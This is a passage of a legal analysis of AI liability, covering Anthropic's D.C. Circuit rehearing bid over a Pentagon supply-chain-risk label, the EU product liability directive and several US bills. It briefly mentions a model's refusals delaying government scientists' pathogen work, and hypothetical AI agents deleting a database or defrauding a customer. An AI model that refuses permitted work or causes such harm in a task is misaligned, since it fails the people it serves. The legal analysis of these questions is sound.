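On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same panel or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Judge Lin's.

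The full court rarely rehears cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that it will probably take this one. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed earlier rulings for the executive. That is a small sample, and it is better evidence of what the court does once it chooses to act than of how often it chooses to act. As of early December, the court does not appear to have decided the petition. Until it does, the exclusion under the 2018 act remains in force.

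The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Neither appeals court has to follow the other. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about Hegseth's motives, the resulting split between appeals courts would be a better candidate for Supreme Court review than the present disagreement between a trial court and an appeals court.

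### When a safeguard counts as a risk

Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, training a model to refuse requests could help a developer in a product liability case but hurt it at the Pentagon. A jury may ask why a developer did not train its model to refuse a dangerous request. Katsas, however, considered Anthropic's training of its model to refuse some requests a reason to see the company as a security risk.

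The CDC incident shows how this might happen. If the refused requests were about dangerous pathogens, a government scientist would have good reason to want answers, and a refusal could delay important work. But if a developer removed the safeguard for everyone and a criminal used the model to make a weapon, the victims could point to the earlier version, with the safeguard, as a safer alternative design.

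A developer can reduce the problem by selling different versions. Anthropic already offers Claude Gov, whose monitoring system cannot interrupt the model and records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. Allowing one kind of request in one version is fairly simple, but it may be harder to separate out the general values that Anthropic trains into Claude, such as respect for privacy, which the D.C. Circuit also described among the company's restrictions. Those values could affect the model's behavior in situations that the developer and buyer have not discussed.

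It is also hard for Anthropic to argue consistently about control. It defeated Michael's original theory by proving that it could not interfere with a model running on military systems. In an injury case over a military deployment, the same evidence would help it argue that it could not have intervened to prevent the accident. The plaintiff would then focus on the choices Anthropic made before delivery, which are what worried the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic could not claim a lack of control over a consumer chatbot, because it runs the model itself.

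The negotiations could become evidence too. If Anthropic had given in and an autonomous weapon using Claude had killed civilians, their families could have cited Amodei's emails to show that the company knew the model was unreliable. Anthropic could have cited the same emails to show it had warned the government, as the government contractor defense requires.

The designation would prove little in such a case. "Supply-chain risk" refers to a danger to the government's systems, not to a product defect, and being excluded from military work does not make a developer immune from other lawsuits. A developer might cite the D.C. Circuit's ruling as evidence that safeguards burden some users, but a refusal that hinders a commander during an operation may not burden a teenager at home.

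## Laws and bills that would fix the classification

Lawsuits over AI so far depend on rules that judges and legislators made for cars, books and counterfeit computer parts. A legislature can instead declare what an AI system is and who pays when it injures someone. The European Union has done this for ordinary injuries. Members of the US Congress have proposed several AI bills, but most deal with testing, disclosure or the power of the states rather than classification.

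### The European directive

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 8, 2026 (the date was December 9 until a correction, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)). The directive's definition of a product includes software, and its preamble names AI systems as an example. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) points out that the preamble also treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. This holds whether customers install the software or use it through the cloud, so OpenAI could not avoid the rules by calling ChatGPT a "software-based service".

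A developer that sells its model through an API can be liable too. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary of the directive, explains that the maker of a defective component is liable for the damage if the product's manufacturer controlled how the component was integrated. The main exception is free, open-source software supplied outside any business. A company that publishes weights to attract paying customers probably could not rely on that exception.

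The directive does not fully settle whether bad advice can make a product defective. Under its preamble, information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the contents of an e-book. In *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court in *Winter* similarly protected the publisher of the mushroom guide. OpenAI could argue that a dangerous medication schedule is also just advice. That argument is weaker for a chatbot, because the directive names AI systems as products and the system composes the advice itself, but courts have yet to consider it under the new rules.

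Under the directive, victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Financial loss alone does not qualify. A business could not claim if an AI agent deleted its database, and neither could the customer defrauded by a sales agent in Ramakrishnan's example.

### Evidence, updates and unknown defects

People suing companies in Europe have traditionally had little access to the companies' internal documents. Under the directive, a victim who shows that her claim is plausible can ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. Reed Smith notes that the court can also make the developer organize and explain the evidence.

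The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the victim has established a defect and her injury is typical of such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury.

Another presumption suits AI particularly well because it applies when technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove. The victim then needs to show only that the defect, or the causal link, is likely. This mostly brings European victims up to the American standard, under which plaintiffs normally have to prove only that their account is more likely than not. Courts in countries such as Germany usually demand something closer to certainty. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

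A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect arose after it released the product. It loses this defense if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product was still under its control. A developer that hosts a chatbot controls it for as long as the service runs. A major update can also count as a new product, which could bring a chatbot released in 2025 under the new rules.

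Manufacturers also have a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is what anyone could have known, so a developer that skipped the research cannot use its own ignorance as a defense. If a chatbot's safeguards are defeated by a new attack unlike any that researchers had described, the developer might have a good defense for the first injury. It would have trouble using the defense for a later injury if it left the chatbot unchanged after researchers published the attack. Countries can depart from this rule, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defense.

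Companies cannot use a contract to exclude or limit their liability under the directive. OpenAI's $100 cap would therefore not apply to an injured European's claim, although a court could reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault.

### Slow adoption

The directive has to become national law before most victims can use it. In August 2026, less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only three of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished. Twelve had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

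A person generally cannot enforce an EU directive against a private company until her country has written it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. An injured person in Hungary may therefore have much better evidence rules for a while than one in Spain.

### Military systems in Europe

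The AI Act, the EU's main AI safety law, does not apply to systems that companies supply or governments use exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. If a frontier developer sells a general model to both armies and hospitals, the act still covers the model's civilian uses.

The liability directive contains no such exclusion. A manufacturer can escape liability if a defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement, but an army's contract specification probably does not count as one. Formally, European law therefore gives military suppliers less protection than American contractors get from *Boyle*. But a civilian injured by a targeting system would struggle to get secret evidence, and she could not use a breach of the AI Act to establish a presumption of defect, because the act would not apply to the system.

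The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue over a developer's carelessness. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the carelessness led to the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the product directive, such as those over pure financial loss, still fall under 27 different national laws.

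### Four American proposals

Congress has not decided whether to treat AI developers as product vendors. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which would protect some developers from lawsuits. In September, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on June 4, two days after President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing. In July they introduced *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a shorter bill based on part of the draft. Both treat the most capable models as sources of catastrophic risk and do not classify them as products or services.

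| | AI LEAD Act | RISE Act | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classification** | AI systems are products | None | None | None |
| **Who may sue a developer** | Individuals, classes of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general | Creates no new claim | Federal and participating state attorneys general, for penalties and court orders | The same as the June draft |
| **Who gets protection from suits** | Nobody, though some deployers can leave a case | Developers that meet disclosure conditions | Licensed auditors | Licensed auditors |
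| **State tort law** | Survives unless it conflicts with the act | Blocked where a developer has immunity | Expressly preserved | General laws preserved, but no mention of common-law claims |
| **Status in early December 2026** | Introduced in the Senate | Introduced in the Senate | A draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act | In House committees |

Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

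### What the AI LEAD Act would change

Durbin said that "our bill will force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind", according to a statement from Hawley's office. Under the bill, a victim could win by proving that a developer designed its system carelessly, gave careless warnings or broke an express promise. The developer would also be strictly liable, even if it had "exercised all possible care", if the system was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in a foreseeable use or misuse.

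The bill does not make clear how strict this would be. It normally requires a victim who alleges careless design to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, but it does not repeat this requirement for the strict liability claim. In the earlier floodgates example with a $1 billion flood, the residents would lose a carelessness claim but might win a strict liability claim under this bill. However, a court could decide that Congress meant to require an alternative design for both claims, as many states now do.

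Other parts of the bill address arguments that developers have made or are likely to make. Its definition of "design" includes the choice of training data and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not argue that it never designed a behavior that emerged in training. Jurors could infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, much as they could under the "malfunction" rule that Ramakrishnan proposes. The bill also covers financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, which makes it broader than the European directive.

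It would bar developers from using terms of use to waive a user's rights, dictate where or how she sues, or unreasonably limit liability. OpenAI can probably enforce its arbitration clause against many adults today, but it could no longer do so in these cases.

The heading of the bill's main liability section refers to harm to a "business or consumer", but the bill lists only individuals, their representatives and government lawyers as people who may sue. An insurer such as Nippon Life would apparently still have to rely on state law.

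A victim could also sue some deployers, meaning the companies and people that use or operate an AI system. If the developer were bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could owe whatever the developer would have owed. This would help victims when the developer cannot pay, but a small clinic could end up paying for a defect in a model it could not inspect. If the developer can pay and is part of the case, a court would dismiss a deployer that had not substantially modified or intentionally misused the system.

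The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it becomes law, even if the injury happened earlier. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns in *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* that this could raise due process and fairness concerns. Developers could reasonably object, since they could not have bought insurance or changed their prices in response to a law that did not yet exist.

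The AI LEAD Act would leave some arguments over classification unresolved. Its findings describe the bill as regulating AI "without implicating expressive speech", but courts, not Congress, decide what the First Amendment protects. The bill also does not mention military systems, and it is unclear how a contractor would use the *Boyle* defense, which displaces state law, against the federal claim the bill would create.

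Transparency Coalition, Fairplay and other groups that campaign for AI transparency and child safety have endorsed the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley introduce bill allowing victims to sue AI companies*. The bill does not appear to have advanced since its introduction, as PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still lists it as "Introduced".

### Compliance as a defense

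Under the AI LEAD Act, a system that broke a safety rule would automatically count as defective with respect to the risk that the rule addressed. A court could count compliance in the developer's favor, but compliance would not defeat an injury claim, although companies often argue that it should. The bill's approach roughly follows existing American product law and makes sense for a technology that changes faster than its regulations.

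The RISE Act would be much more favorable to developers. It covers errors by AI systems that professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use to serve clients. A developer would be immune from liability if it published a model card (a summary of how a model works and performs) and design specifications, explained the system's known weaknesses to its professional users, and kept this information up to date. It would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct.

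The argument for this trade is that a doctor can check an AI system's answer, and can check it better if she knows where the system tends to fail. A patient could still sue a careless doctor. But if a model missed a tumor it should have caught, and the doctor had reasonably relied on the published error rates, the patient could collect nothing from either the doctor or the developer, even if the developer had trained the model carelessly. The RISE Act would not affect most of the current chatbot suits, because the people in them used ChatGPT directly rather than through a professional.

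A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have applied a similar idea to disasters. It would have protected a frontier developer from liability for events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Wired reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

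SB 3444 is nearly the reverse of Trout's proposal for catastrophic losses, because it would leave victims with neither a negligence claim nor an insurance fund. It would also give developers less reason to spend money on prevention, since publishing a report costs very little compared with a $1 billion loss.

California moved in the other direction with AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or blame someone else. Developers have rarely tried the autonomy defense, but AB 316 may become more important as AI agents do more without human direction.

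Most frontier-AI laws that states have passed concern transparency, not compensation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers bills through June 2026, found that states had enacted modest measures resembling existing industry practice, while the most ambitious proposals failed. California and New York require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, and Illinois lawmakers passed a bill, SB 315, that adds outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). These state laws are the main targets of the bills in the House.

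### Audits and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act concerns the risk that a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Developers would have to publish reports on their models and notify the Commerce Department of serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed auditor to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, but none of the money would go to victims.

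If a licensed auditor approved a model that then caused a catastrophe, the auditor would be immune from all claims except those for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The rule borrows its definition of willful misconduct from the federal law that shields vaccine makers in a pandemic, and the June draft still contained that law's reference to a "covered countermeasure administered to" the victim.

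Without some protection, few firms might agree to audit a model that could cause a $1 billion loss. But the immunity gives auditors, whom the developers pay, one less reason to be careful. Unlike the Price-Anderson system for nuclear plants, the FRONTIER Act would not pair this protection with compulsory insurance.

The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with new findings. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

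No other official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on that ground by any other means. Under such a law, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 because of an imminent catastrophe, though it might still have argued that its real concern was foreign access to the model. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so it would not cover the military's lawful use of a model. The effect is similar to that of the military exclusion in the EU's AI Act.

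### One national rule or fifty

Supporters of the House bills want federal law to preempt, or displace, state rules for frontier developers. A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so the strictest state can in effect set the rules for the whole country. According to Obernolte's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the June draft, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" that would make it harder to compete with China. In an op-ed that DLA Piper quotes, Obernolte and Trahan argued that protection from AI should not depend on a person's zip code.

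Opponents reply that Congress might remove the state rules and put little in their place. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the June draft within hours. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, also rejected its preemption, the Washington Examiner reported. A coalition letter, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, notes that the Senate voted 99 to 1 against an earlier attempt to block state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Charlie Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal plan yet for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress changed its preemption.

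The draft would have blocked only state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, and only for three years. States could still have regulated how companies sell and use AI, so the coalition's description of the draft as a "federal ban on state regulation of AI" is too strong. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described the draft as a compromise on both the scope and the duration of preemption.

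More importantly for injured people, the June draft preserved every remedy under state common law, the judge-made law that includes most negligence claims. Oddly, the draft would have stopped a state legislature from requiring developers to run a particular safety test before releasing a model, but a jury in the same state could have found a developer negligent for skipping it. Preempting a tort claim differs greatly from preempting a regulation, because a federal regulation can usually replace a state one, while a victim who loses her tort claim may have no other way to get compensation.

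Two Supreme Court cases about medical products show the difference. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery. Congress had barred states from imposing their own "requirements" on such devices, and the Court held that these included duties under state tort law, so the patient's family lost its main claims over the design and warnings. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. Federal regulators had approved the drug's label, but Congress had not preempted state tort claims like hers over drugs, so the Court upheld her award.

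The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the June draft because it preempts state rules only on disclosing catastrophic risks, auditing developers and reporting incidents. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets in its *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026). But the Act is riskier for victims, because its preemption section has no expiry date and leaves out the sentence that preserved common-law remedies. The section also uses the word "requirement", as the statute in *Riegel* did.

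Suppose a model helps a terrorist release a pathogen, and the victims claim that the developer should have warned the public about what its tests had shown. The developer could cite *Riegel* and argue that a verdict against it would create a new state requirement to disclose catastrophic risks. The victims would reply that the bill preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, and that negligence law has long applied to everyone. The victims would probably win that argument, and a claim about the model's design would be even less likely to be preempted, but Congress could remove the doubt by restoring one sentence.

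The bill is less of a threat to the families now suing over chatbots, because their claims do not involve catastrophic risk and the bill separately lets states protect minors from content that promotes self-harm. California's AB 316 would probably remain in force too, because it concerns what a defendant can argue in court, not disclosure or audits.

The FRONTIER Act has six sponsors from both parties, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action since the House referred it to two committees on July 23. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a separate AI safety bill, as LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

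Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, auditors would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said the override provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Whether the new wording mentions the right to sue would matter to victims of a future accident.
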